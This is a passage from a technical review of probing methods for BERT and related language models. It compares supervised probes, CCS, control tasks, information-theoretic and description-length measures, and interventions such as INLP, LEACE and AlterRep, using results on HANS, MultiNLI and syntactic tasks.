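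CCS can thus recover correct answers that a model does not give, but a low score does not show that the information is missing. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe that sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the question contains the word *lawyer*, and does the reverse when it does not, has zero loss whatever the true answers are.

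The proof does not establish which property a probe will find in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues tested that too. They added "Banana" to the end of half of a set of movie reviews and "Shed" to the rest, then ran CCS on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probe's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance. In many runs, it instead perfectly separated the reviews by the added word. Plots of the vectors still showed the difference between positive and negative reviews, but less prominently. CCS tends to find the most prominent property that remains after the averages are removed.

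### HANS after 16,000 training examples

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux fine-tuned BERT-large on between 25 and 16,000 MultiNLI pairs, leaving out the neutral ones. They then rewrote MultiNLI and HANS pairs as yes-or-no questions that begin "Does it follow that" and applied both probes to the classification token's vector in layer 23 of 24. The scores below for fine-tuned models are averages of five probe runs:

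| Fine-tuning pairs | MultiNLI, logistic regression | HANS, logistic regression | MultiNLI, CCS | HANS, CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.61 | just above 0.50 | just above 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 8,000 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 16,000 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 8,000 MultiNLI and 8,000 HANS | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

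After 16,000 training pairs, the model's answers on HANS still scored close to chance, as they would if it always answered "entailment". The supervised probe reached 0.72. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux conclude that the model keeps relevant information that its answers do not reflect.

The dip to 0.58 at 8,000 pairs is odd, since it puts the fine-tuned model below the pretrained one. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux got the same result each time they repeated the measurement and could not fully explain it. Part of the dip seems specific to layer 23. In that model, the probe's MultiNLI score was also lower in layer 23 (0.73) than in the layers on either side (0.80 in both), and its HANS score recovered to 0.64 in layer 24. But that is still below the probe's 0.70 in layer 23 after 1,000 pairs.

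Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux treat the gap between the MultiNLI and HANS scores as a measure of how much the model relies on heuristics. The gap appears after 1,000 pairs and is widest in the last five layers. But they trained the supervised probe on correct HANS labels, so its training never rewarded it for predicting a heuristic's wrong answer. A low HANS score means that the correct label is hard to read from the vectors, which could have causes other than reliance on heuristics.

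Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux take the low CCS scores as a sign that the models rely more on heuristics than the supervised probe suggests. But the scores may also reflect failures of CCS itself, which missed information that was certainly there. On MultiNLI after 16,000 pairs, three of the five CCS runs scored between 0.52 and 0.55, although logistic regression never scored below 0.85. The other two CCS runs did well, which brought the average to 0.65.

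On HANS, all five runs stayed between 0.50 and 0.52, so the failure is more consistent. Most likely, these vectors don't prominently encode whether a HANS pair is an entailment. The failure isn't direct evidence of the overlap heuristic, because every HANS pair has high overlap, and subtracting the averages removes what all the pairs share.

### Why one study finds 96% and the other 72%

Both studies find more in BERT's vectors than in its answers, but the size of the effect differs greatly. Their designs differ in almost every respect:

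| | Delbari and Pilehvar | Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT-base | BERT-large |
| Fine-tuning data | about 392,000 pairs, three labels | up to 16,000 pairs, two labels |
| Layer | last | next to last |
| Input to the frozen model | premise and hypothesis | yes-or-no question with an answer |
| Numbers in each vector | 768 | 1,024 |
| HANS pairs for the probe | up to 30,000 | 2,000 per run, for training and testing |

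The amount of fine-tuning data is probably one reason. When Delbari and Pilehvar trained BERT on between 5% and 100% of MultiNLI, the HANS classes became easier to separate as the data grew. Sixteen thousand pairs are about 4% of MultiNLI, less than the smallest share they tested. Model size is probably not the reason, since they also found strong separability in BERT-large.

The input format may also have lowered the second study's scores, because that study rewrote the pairs as questions only after fine-tuning. A probe with over a thousand weights is also hard to train on fewer than 2,000 examples, because it can fit chance patterns in the training half that do not recur in the test half. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes.

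### Entailment or templates

Delbari and Pilehvar infer from the 95.6% that the encoder has acquired real knowledge of inference. The figure may be slightly too high, because they may have scored the probe on the same pairs they used to fit it. Half the HANS pairs are entailed, so a boundary fitted to shuffled labels should score 50% on pairs it has not seen, but theirs scored 56%. A linear fit with 768 weights to 30,000 random labels would be expected to match about 56% of those same labels, which suggests that they scored this control on the pairs used to fit it. Even if they scored the real labels the same way, a probe that can memorize so little could not reach 95.6% by memorizing.

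The templates are a more serious problem. All the pairs from any one of the 30 HANS templates have the same label, so a probe could score 100% by recognizing the template, without detecting entailment. If the pairs from each template formed a tight cluster, a flat boundary in 768 dimensions could generally separate the 30 clusters into any two groups. The probe would then fit HANS just as well if every template had the wrong label.

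Shuffling the labels of individual pairs cannot show whether a probe has only learned which label goes with each template, because shuffling breaks that link. A better control would assign each template one random label and give that label to all of its pairs. Testing on new pairs would not be enough either. HANS has a separate training set, but *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), which describes both sets, reports only 30 templates in all, so new pairs may come from templates the probe has already seen.

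Fitting a probe's boundary on some templates and scoring it on others would directly test whether it has only learned a label for each construction. McCoy and colleagues ran this kind of test when they retrained the whole model. The retrained model transferred to some constructions but rejected all passives in others, so learning a label for each construction is a real possibility. Neither of the 2025 studies reports such a test for its probes.

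Some of Delbari and Pilehvar's other evidence is harder to explain by templates alone. The two HANS classes were visibly separate in their three-dimensional plots, where a flat boundary has far less freedom than in 768 dimensions. In three dimensions, it can produce at most 8,180 of the roughly one billion possible ways to divide 30 points into two classes. However, the plots don't include an accuracy score for the boundary. The classes also became more separable with training on MultiNLI, which contains no HANS templates, but fine-tuning could have made the constructions themselves easier to tell apart.

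Delbari and Pilehvar plot HANS in pretrained BERT but give no score for how separable it is. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux's supervised probe scored 0.61 on HANS before any fine-tuning and 0.72 after fine-tuning on 16,000 pairs. Since 0.61 is halfway between chance and 0.72, about half of the probe's above-chance score was already present before the model had seen any inference labels.

Delbari and Pilehvar found low separability when they trained BERT to recognize paraphrases and tested it on PAWS, a challenge set of sentence pairs with high word overlap. A new boundary scored 61.4%, barely above the 57.2% for shuffled labels. They take this as a sign that the HANS result reflects something the inference models learned. But PAWS, unlike HANS, is not built from 30 fixed templates, so we would also expect this contrast if the probe had recognized templates in HANS.

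The numerical result raises the same question. *Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz et al., 2019) built pairs such as "There are 3 apples on the table" and "There are more than 2 apples on the table". BERT trained on MultiNLI labeled 39.8% of them correctly, close to the 42.6% in Delbari and Pilehvar's test. After enough further training on such pairs, it was nearly perfect on new sentences.

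Rozen and colleagues then trained the model only on numbers from 30 to 49. It did well on new pairs in that range, but its accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299 stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. They suspect that it had mostly memorized which number in a pair was larger. They retrained the whole model, so their result does not show what a linear probe would find in frozen vectors. It does show that a model can reach near-perfect accuracy on numerical pairs without a general ability to compare numbers. Delbari and Pilehvar do not report fitting their boundary on one range of numbers and testing it on another.

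## Linguistic properties encoded where the task cannot use them

Ravichander and colleagues tested whether finding tense with a probe in an encoder trained on MultiNLI shows that the encoder learned tense because inference requires it. They trained encoders on data in which tense could not help predict the label, then probed them for tense.

### Training on a single tense

A property that has the same value in every example cannot help a model choose between labels. Ravichander and colleagues therefore used a parser to select the MultiNLI pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. This control dataset, as they call it, has 69,652 training pairs. They built two more, one with only singular subjects (102,452 training pairs) and one with only singular objects (43,178).

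For comparison, they trained the same encoders on equally large samples of ordinary MultiNLI, where tense and number vary. One encoder sums word vectors. The other three are versions of a BiLSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions. A small neural probe then learned to predict tense or number from the frozen sentence vectors, using separate sentences in which the property did vary. The table shows its accuracy on the BiLSTM that averages its word vectors, where chance is 50%:

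| Property | Property varied in training | Property fixed in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.93% | 82.79% |
| Number of the subject | 79.53% | 78.81% |
| Number of the object | 76.11% | 75.48% |

Holding the property constant never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points in any of the four encoders. The probe could not have succeeded by memorizing which verbs are past tense, because none of the verbs in its test sentences appeared in its training sentences.

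The filter's tense labels agreed with those of the probing benchmark only 89% of the time, so the past-tense dataset probably kept some present-tense sentences, but these could hardly explain why the two columns are almost equal. The comparison also does not show how useful tense is in ordinary MultiNLI, since we would expect similar columns if tense rarely affects the label there. Whether or not tense is useful in ordinary MultiNLI, a probe accuracy of 83% is no evidence that the training task needs it.

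### What the word vectors contribute

All these encoders started from GloVe word vectors, which were pretrained on large amounts of text. Ravichander and colleagues replaced these vectors with randomly initialized ones trained only on MultiNLI. For the averaging BiLSTM, this time trained on the full dataset, tense accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, and the scores for subject and object number each fell by about nine points. So roughly two thirds of the probe's lead over chance on tense depended on the pretrained vectors.

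They then combined the two tests, starting from random word vectors and holding the tense constant. The probe scored 63.1%, compared with 63.8% when tense varied. The vectors therefore encode some information about tense even without pretraining and when the task has no use for it. Words such as "yesterday" may account for part of this, since they hint at the tense regardless of the verb.

Ravichander and colleagues did not test transformers, so their figures do not apply directly to BERT. But pretraining supplies BERT's whole encoder, not just its word vectors, so it is even harder to attribute what a probe finds to the fine-tuning task.

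### A letter that never matters

Real sentences contain many correlated properties, so Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial inference task. Premises and hypotheses are strings of the letters *a* and *b*, and a premise entails a hypothesis if both start with the same letter. For example, "a" entails "ab" but not "ba". They then inserted a *c* somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The *c* is unrelated to the label or to anything else in the string.

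A BiLSTM solved the task perfectly, and a probe on its vectors correctly predicted whether a string contained a *c* 90.3% of the time, against 50.2% for always giving the more common answer. The network updates its vector at every letter. Training only requires the first letter to be recoverable from that vector, and the objective doesn't penalize traces of the other letters.

When Ravichander and colleagues reduced the number of units in the network, task accuracy stayed the same but the probe's accuracy fell, so the smaller networks kept less of this noise. Larger probes did not consistently find more of it. Spare capacity in the encoder therefore seems to affect how much noise it keeps, which is a reason for caution when probing vectors as large as BERT's.

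Ravichander and colleagues conclude that probes should not be used to identify what a model relies on, and recommend interventions on the representations instead. They still see a use for probes when another system will take the vectors as input, because the information in the vectors then matters regardless of how it got there.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Control datasets test whether the training task explains a probe's success. They do not test how much of that success comes from the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed that problem by giving every distinct word a random label, which it keeps in all contexts. For part-of-speech tagging, the labels might look like this:

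| Word and context | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| "dance" in "the dance ended" | noun | preposition |
| "dance" in "the doctors dance" | verb | preposition |
| "doctors" in "the doctors dance" | noun | adverb |

To learn the control labels, a probe has to recognize each word. Hewitt and Liang measured selectivity, the gap between real and control accuracy, on the first layer of ELMo:

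| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe gained a tenth of a point over the simpler probe on the real task and more than 21 points on the random one. Its high accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about the vectors. On a harder task, finding each word's head in the dependency tree, the same kind of probe scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on random ones. But its score on the real labels still beat the simpler probe's 89.0%, so requiring selectivity can mean missing information that the simpler probe cannot extract.

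Selectivity can also distinguish representations on which probes are about equally accurate. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied less on word identity with the trained layer.

This comparison also shows that the control task does not measure the probe alone, as it is supposed to. The same linear probe scored 71.2% on it with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with the second, because a representation that makes words easy to identify helps with random labels too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives another example, using a probe that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier. That probe scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task,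 although other tests suggested that it learned little by itself.

A control task has to match the shortcut that a probe might use. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that random word labels are unnecessary when the test words never occur in training, as in Ravichander and colleagues' experiments. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes vectors from different positions in a model's written reasoning, where position alone can reveal the answer. One of its controls therefore assigns the same random label to all vectors from a given position. Probes on HANS need the same kind of control for its templates.

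### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be weak. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between a property T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after. A probe's average log loss on the true distribution cannot be lower than H(T | R), so a probe with lower loss gives a closer estimate of it. On this definition, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that reveals what the representation contains.

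The definition has an awkward consequence. Computation cannot add information about T that the sentence S did not already contain. If BERT also gives every sentence different vectors, then an ideal decoder, BERT⁻¹, could recover the sentence from them, so nothing has been lost either:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, and we know this without training a probe.

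Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different inputs give different vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of this for left-to-right transformers. With standard random initialization and training, different prompts give different vectors at the last token with probability one. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the vectors of GPT-2 Small without error. The proof does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions, but the assumption is just as plausible there.

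The proof also applies to untrained networks, so a transformer with random weights preserves all the syntactic information in its input. The model that sums word vectors loses some of that information because it discards word order.

"Encoded" has to mean "easy to extract", because a definition that only required information to be present in principle would not distinguish a trained BERT from an untrained one. Pimentel and colleagues end by calling for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, and their own estimates show why it is needed. In six of eleven languages, they found slightly less information about parts of speech in multilingual BERT than in fastText's context-free word vectors. In theory this is impossible, since BERT's vectors also identify the word. The probes had limited training data and failed to extract all the information in BERT's vectors.

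BERT did better in every language at naming the relation between two linked words, a task that depends more on context. For English, the initial uncertainty about the relation was 4.48 bits. FastText's vectors left 1.00 bit and BERT's left 0.45. Pimentel and colleagues divide this difference by the initial uncertainty and describe it as at most 12% more information. But BERT also removed more than half of the uncertainty that fastText left.

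The objection also changes how to read a failed probe. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. But *Excess Separability* (2026) treats a failed linear probe as weak evidence that a property is absent, since it shows only that a linear classifier could not find the property at that point in the model. A linear probe's failure does matter for BERT's final classification vector, because the classifier head applied to it is also linear.

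### Measures of how easy extraction is

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what an observer can compute. An intercepted message in code contains the enemy's plans in the ordinary mathematical sense, but it is useless to someone who cannot decrypt it. For a set V of allowed predictors, the usable information that X provides about Y is

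I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Each term is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can achieve, first without X and then with it. Their difference is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, but computation can create usable information if V contains only linear classifiers.

In the task with *a* and *b*, for example, each first letter can be written as 1 or −1. The pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are entailments, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are not. No straight line separates the two groups. If a network multiplies the two numbers, the product is 1 for every entailment and −1 for every other pair, so a linear classifier can separate them perfectly. Multiplication adds no information to the pair, but it puts the answer in a form that a simple classifier, such as a classifier head, can use.

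*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures in bits how much effort it takes to extract a property from vectors. In its setup, two people have the same vectors, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next batch, and they repeat this with more and more data. A label takes −log₂ p bits if the probe gave it probability p, so one predicted with probability 0.9 takes 0.15 bits and one predicted with probability 0.5 takes one bit. The total is small if the probe learns the property from few examples.

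On ELMo's first layer, a large neural probe had fairly similar accuracy on real and random part-of-speech labels (97.5% and 91.9%), but the real labels took 96 kilobits to send and the random ones took 515. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), yet the random labels still took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones. Description length thus shows a difference that accuracy hides, without the need to hand-pick a weak probe.

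In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) score probes separately on accuracy and complexity. Considering only accuracy leads back to the information-theoretic objection, while considering only simplicity favors one-hot vectors, which encode just the word's identity, because a very simple probe can use little else. They train many probes on each representation and keep those that no other probe beats on both scores. These probes form the Pareto frontier, and the area under it, the hypervolume, summarizes how accurate probes can be at each level of complexity. One of their complexity measures is how well a probe can memorize shuffled labels.

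BERT's advantage over simpler representations depended heavily on the task. A dictionary lookup without vectors labeled 86% of English parts of speech correctly. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT on this task at every level of one complexity measure. When the probe had to find every word's head in the sentence, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random word vectors. BERT also led in three of the other four languages, but not in Marathi, where training data were scarce.

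The structural probe has to recover a whole tree, so its task resembles this harder one. The objection that a word list would do as well therefore applies less to its results than to results on parts of speech.

### Probing tests that a lookup can pass

Probing datasets can have artifacts, as NLI datasets do. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 datasets for edge probing. In edge probing, a classifier receives the vectors of one or two stretches of text and predicts a label, such as a part of speech or a grammatical relation. They looked for test items that also occur in the training data with a single label, which a probe could answer by memorization.

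By their count, such items make up 97.1% of the part-of-speech test in the Penn Treebank and 62.2% of its test for grammatical relations. The first figure seems too high for a strict lookup, since common words such as "that" have several parts of speech. The share was much lower in some datasets, including one for classifying the relation between two nouns, where it was 3.4%.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed these items from the tests and compared BERT with a copy that had random weights. The figures for all items below are calculated from the percentage drops they report, for a linear probe:

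| Task | All items, BERT and random copy | Remaining items, BERT and random copy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97%, 66% | 83%, 25% |
| Type of grammatical relation (Penn Treebank) | 87%, 53% | 79%, 34% |
| Semantic roles (OntoNotes) | 73%, 51% | 68%, 44% |
| Whether two words are linked (Penn Treebank) | 69%, 66% | 64%, 63% |

In 11 of the 17 datasets, the random encoder lost more accuracy than the pretrained one, which suggests that probes on random vectors depend more on memorization. Ray Choudhury and Kalra therefore argue that once the easy items are removed from such datasets, ordinary probes can show the benefit of pretraining without measures like description length.

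The wider gap may reflect information about individual words rather than syntax. Many of the remaining items contain words that were not in the probe's training data. BERT's pretraining data may well have included them, so its vectors can place a noun that is new to the probe near familiar nouns, whatever the sentence around it. Comparing BERT with fastText on the same items would help separate information about words from information about structure.

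In the last row, the task closest to the structural probe's, pretraining made almost no difference, probably because of the test's design. The probe receives the average of the two words' vectors, and a linear classifier applied to an average can only add up a separate score for each word. It cannot check whether "doctor" and "danced" belong together, as the structural probe does by measuring the distance between them. Adding a hidden layer, which can combine the scores in more complex ways, increased BERT's lead on the remaining items from 1.3 to 6.7 points.

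## Removing or changing syntactic information to see whether predictions change

To find out whether a model uses a property that a probe detects, researchers alter that property in the model's internal vectors, let the model finish its computation, and compare the new output with the original.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted information about particular properties, such as part of speech, from BERT's vectors. If BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse once its vectors no longer distinguish nouns from verbs. If the predictions don't change, they argue, the property contributes little to them.

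### Erasing a property by projection

To delete a property, Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It starts by training a linear probe, which scores each vector h by its product with a direction w. If w has length 1, the part of h that lies along w is (w·h)w, and subtracting it gives

h′ = h − (w·h)w

Every h′ scores zero, so this probe can no longer distinguish the labels. The vectors that score zero form the probe's nullspace, which gives the method its name.

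Suppose that a model stores each word as two numbers, and that a probe with w = (0.6, 0.8) labels a word as a noun if its score is positive and as a verb if it is negative:

| Word | Vector | Score | Vector after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | (−1, 7) | 5 | (−4, 3) |
| doctors | (7, 1) | 5 | (4, −3) |
| dances | (−7, −1) | −5 | (−4, 3) |
| dance (plural verb) | (1, −7) | −5 | (4, −3) |

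After the projection, "doctor" and "dances" are at the same point, so no probe can separate nouns from verbs. Singular and plural words are still at different points, because number lies along a direction perpendicular to w. If the two directions had not been perpendicular, the projection would have removed some of the information about number as well.

In real vectors, a new probe trained on h′ usually finds other directions that predict the property. INLP removes those too, and keeps repeating this until a new probe barely beats always guessing the most common label. Each round removes about one direction per label, so INLP removes many dimensions when a property has many labels. In the example, a second round would leave nothing of the vector.

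Removing anything from the vectors may worsen the model's predictions, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions. They count the targeted removal as evidence that the model uses the property only if it worsens predictions more than the random removal does. The second control gives the correct labels back, as 32 extra numbers per word, and retrains the output layer. If the predictions do not recover, INLP must have removed something besides the property. If they do recover, that is weaker evidence that INLP removed only the property, because the retrained layer may use the labels to make up for other damage.

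### What BERT's word predictions lose

Elazar and colleagues first applied INLP to the last layer of BERT-base, just before the output layer that predicts words. BERT could see the words it had to predict, so it got about 94% of them right before any removal:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
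| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.32% | 93.86% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Dependency relation, 41 labels | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% |

A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet erasing that information slightly raised the model's word-prediction accuracy from 94.00%. Erasing coarse parts of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by 4 or 5. Retraining with the correct parts of speech supplied brought accuracy back up to 97%, about the same as retraining in the same way on vectors with nothing erased.

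The result for phrase boundaries holds only when they are erased from the last layer and BERT can see the word it is predicting. With the words hidden, as in pretraining, accuracy was 57.71% before any erasure. Erasing phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 points and erasing phrase ends by 1.5, compared with 0.2 and 0.4 for random directions. When Elazar and colleagues erased the boundaries from earlier layers, accuracy fell most for layers 5 to 7. They suggest that BERT processes phrase boundaries in those layers and no longer needs them at the end.

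Removing part-of-speech information from BERT reduced its accuracy at predicting hidden words from 78% to 4% for conjunctions and from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final". It no longer reliably predicted grammatical words where the sentences needed them, as we would expect if it had been using part of speech to make its predictions.

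### The dependency result and its rerun

The dependency labels specify a word's relation to its head but do not identify the head, so even a clear result would not show that BERT uses the whole tree that the structural probe recovers.

The result is unclear. The targeted removal lowered BERT's word accuracy to 7.05%, but removing 738 random directions from its 768-dimensional space lowered it almost as far, to 12.31%. Restoring the correct relations raised accuracy only to 73.78%, so INLP had evidently removed other information too. When the words were hidden, INLP removed 820 directions, more than the space's 768 dimensions, and accuracy was 4.67% after both the targeted and the random removal. The vectors probably held no information by then, with the output layer giving the same answer everywhere.

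Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency information is important for word prediction, but their experiment supports this only weakly. Removing dependency information lowered accuracy by five points more than random removal did, and there was no difference when the words were hidden. The experiment doesn't show that dependency information is unimportant either, because random removal alone destroyed nearly all of the model's accuracy and left little for a targeted removal to damage.

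Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and got the reverse order, with 8.74% after INLP and 4.67% after random removal. Their measurements suggest that the control is flawed. In the version with hidden words, INLP's 738 directions overlapped so much that removing them reduced the data's independent dimensions by only 425. Random directions almost never overlap like this, so the control removes far more dimensions.

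They then tried mean projection and LEACE, which need to remove only one direction per label. Mean projection finds each direction by subtracting the average vector of all other words from the average vector of the words with that label. LEACE is proven to remove all linear information about the property.

| Method for erasing dependency relations | Visible words: targeted, random | Hidden words: targeted, random |
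|---|---|---|
| None | 94.12% | 56.98% |
| INLP | 8.74%, 4.67% | 16.96%, 9.24% |
| Mean projection | 79.49%, 93.98% | 44.61%, 56.70% |
| LEACE | 86.82%, 93.71% | 48.20%, 56.54% |

Removing 41 random directions barely changes accuracy, so the remaining loss of 7 to 14 points must come from the specific directions the methods removed. When the words were visible, restoring the correct relations raised accuracy above 96%. These results are much better evidence that BERT uses something about dependency relations to predict words, although the effect is far smaller than the original fall of 87 points.

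Part of the loss may still come from erasing other properties. For example, the word "the" nearly always has the same relation to its head, so erasing relations also erases some information about parts of speech. The size of the effect also depends on the method, and each figure comes from a single run.

### Writing a different parse into the vectors

Deleting a property can only make predictions worse, and many kinds of damage do that. Changing the property's value allows a more specific test, because the predictions should change in a particular direction.

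Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". If she saw both of them, the missing verb is "were". If a new clause starts at "the dog", it is "was". The researchers trained structural probes on each layer of BERT-large and then used them in reverse. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the word vectors until the probe's output matched one of the two parses. In its simplest form, each step is

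z′ ← z′ − η ∇L(p(z′), s′)

Here z′ starts as BERT's original vectors, p(z′) is the tree the probe predicts from them, s′ is the desired tree, and L measures the error. The gradient ∇L shows how to change the vectors to reduce that error, and η is the step size. BERT's remaining layers then process the altered vectors as usual.

Altering layers 6 to 14, among others, to encode the parse in which two animals are falling made plural verbs more likely. The results were similar for "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where one parse calls for a word like "she" and the other for an adverb. Probes for the distance between words in the parse tree produced the effect, especially nonlinear probes, but probes for the depth of words in the tree did not.

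A version of BERT fine-tuned for question answering showed no consistent effect on questions whose answers should depend on the parse, such as who had the telescope in "The girl saw the boy with the telescope". The 2021 paper suggested that this model might not use syntax, but a follow-up found another explanation.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) point out in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* that a vector may hold two copies of the same information. If the probe uses one copy and the model uses the other, changing the vector through the probe does not change the model's output. They estimated that half of the numbers in each BERT vector carry 2.2 nats of information about a word's depth in the tree (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the other half carry 2.6, and the full vector carries only 2.7. Most of the depth information in one half is therefore also in the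 other.

They solved this by hiding a random part of the vector from the probe at each training step, so that the probe had to learn every copy of the syntactic information. When they used these *dropout probes* to change the parse, the question-answering model's answers changed too, so the earlier negative result had come from the probes rather than the model. Writing the correct parse into the model's vectors also improved its answers on a set of 288 difficult prompts.

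The same probes showed no effect in two inference models, one trained on MultiNLI and the other on MultiNLI plus HANS. For pairs such as "The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green" and "The keys are green", both models always answered "entailment", and changing the parse never moved their probabilities by more than one percentage point. On 486 HANS pairs, including the doctor and actor example, the first model scored 50% and the second 99%. Using the probes to insert the correct parse did not significantly change either score. The 2022 paper takes these results as a sign that the models might not use syntax.

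That fits the first model's reliance on heuristics, but the HANS test is weak evidence about the second. A model that already scores 99% can barely improve when given a correct parse, so inserting a wrong one would have been more informative. Even the first model's vectors may already have encoded the right tree, in which case adding it again would change little. The ambiguous pairs avoid this problem because they have two valid parses. However, if a model is nearly certain of its answer, its predictions may still shift too little to measure.

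### Moving a verb into a relative clause

In "The skater that the officers love ___ happy", the verb should be "is" to agree with "skater". A model that wrongly placed the blank inside the relative clause would tend to choose "are" to agree with "officers". In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tested whether changing only what BERT's vectors encode about the clause boundary could cause this error.

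Their method, AlterRep, finds directions with INLP but reverses the vector's component along them instead of deleting it. In the two-dimensional example, reversing the component of "doctor" along w turns (−1, 7) into (−7, −1), which is the vector for "dances". Ravfogel and colleagues used eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. They learned these directions from past-tense sentences, where most English verbs have the same form for singular and plural, so the directions were unlikely to encode number.

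Before any change, BERT gave the wrong verb an average probability of 8%. Encoding the blank as inside the clause raised this average by up to 14 percentage points. Encoding it as outside the clause lowered the average by at most 2 points because it was already low. In sentences where BERT had originally given the wrong verb the higher probability, the drop was as large as 16 points.

These effects appeared only in layers 5 to 8 of 12, although probes could detect the clause boundary in every layer. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, so BERT's encoding of the boundary is partly general. But even after the strongest change, the correct verb remained more likely on average, so BERT must also have other ways of finding the subject.

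Ravfogel and colleagues suggest a similar experiment for inference models, in which researchers would reverse who acts and who is acted on in the vectors and see whether answers on HANS change. This would directly test whether a model uses sentence roles when the subject and object are swapped.

### Erasing what an inference label depends on

Nobody knows in advance which properties word prediction needs, which is a drawback in a test case. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, therefore chose inference pairs whose label follows from two known features. The hypothesis in each pair repeats the premise with one noun phrase replaced.

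For example, "The doctor saw a poodle" entails "The doctor saw a dog", because "dog" is the more general term. Negation reverses the direction, so "The doctor did not see a dog" entails "The doctor did not see a poodle". The label depends on how the two terms are related and on the context's monotonicity, meaning whether it preserves or reverses the direction of inference.

Rozanova and colleagues applied INLP to the classification token's last-layer vector in several fine-tuned models. One was a large RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI and on extra examples of this type of inference:

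| Information erased | Probe accuracy, before and after | Inference accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the terms | 80.58%, 40.23% | 79.79%, 79.85% |
| Monotonicity of the context | 87.65%, 41.43% | 79.79%, 79.70% |
| Both features combined | 64.48%, 20.53% | 79.79%, 80.11% |
| The correct label itself | 78.05%, 40.56% | 79.79%, 78.22% |

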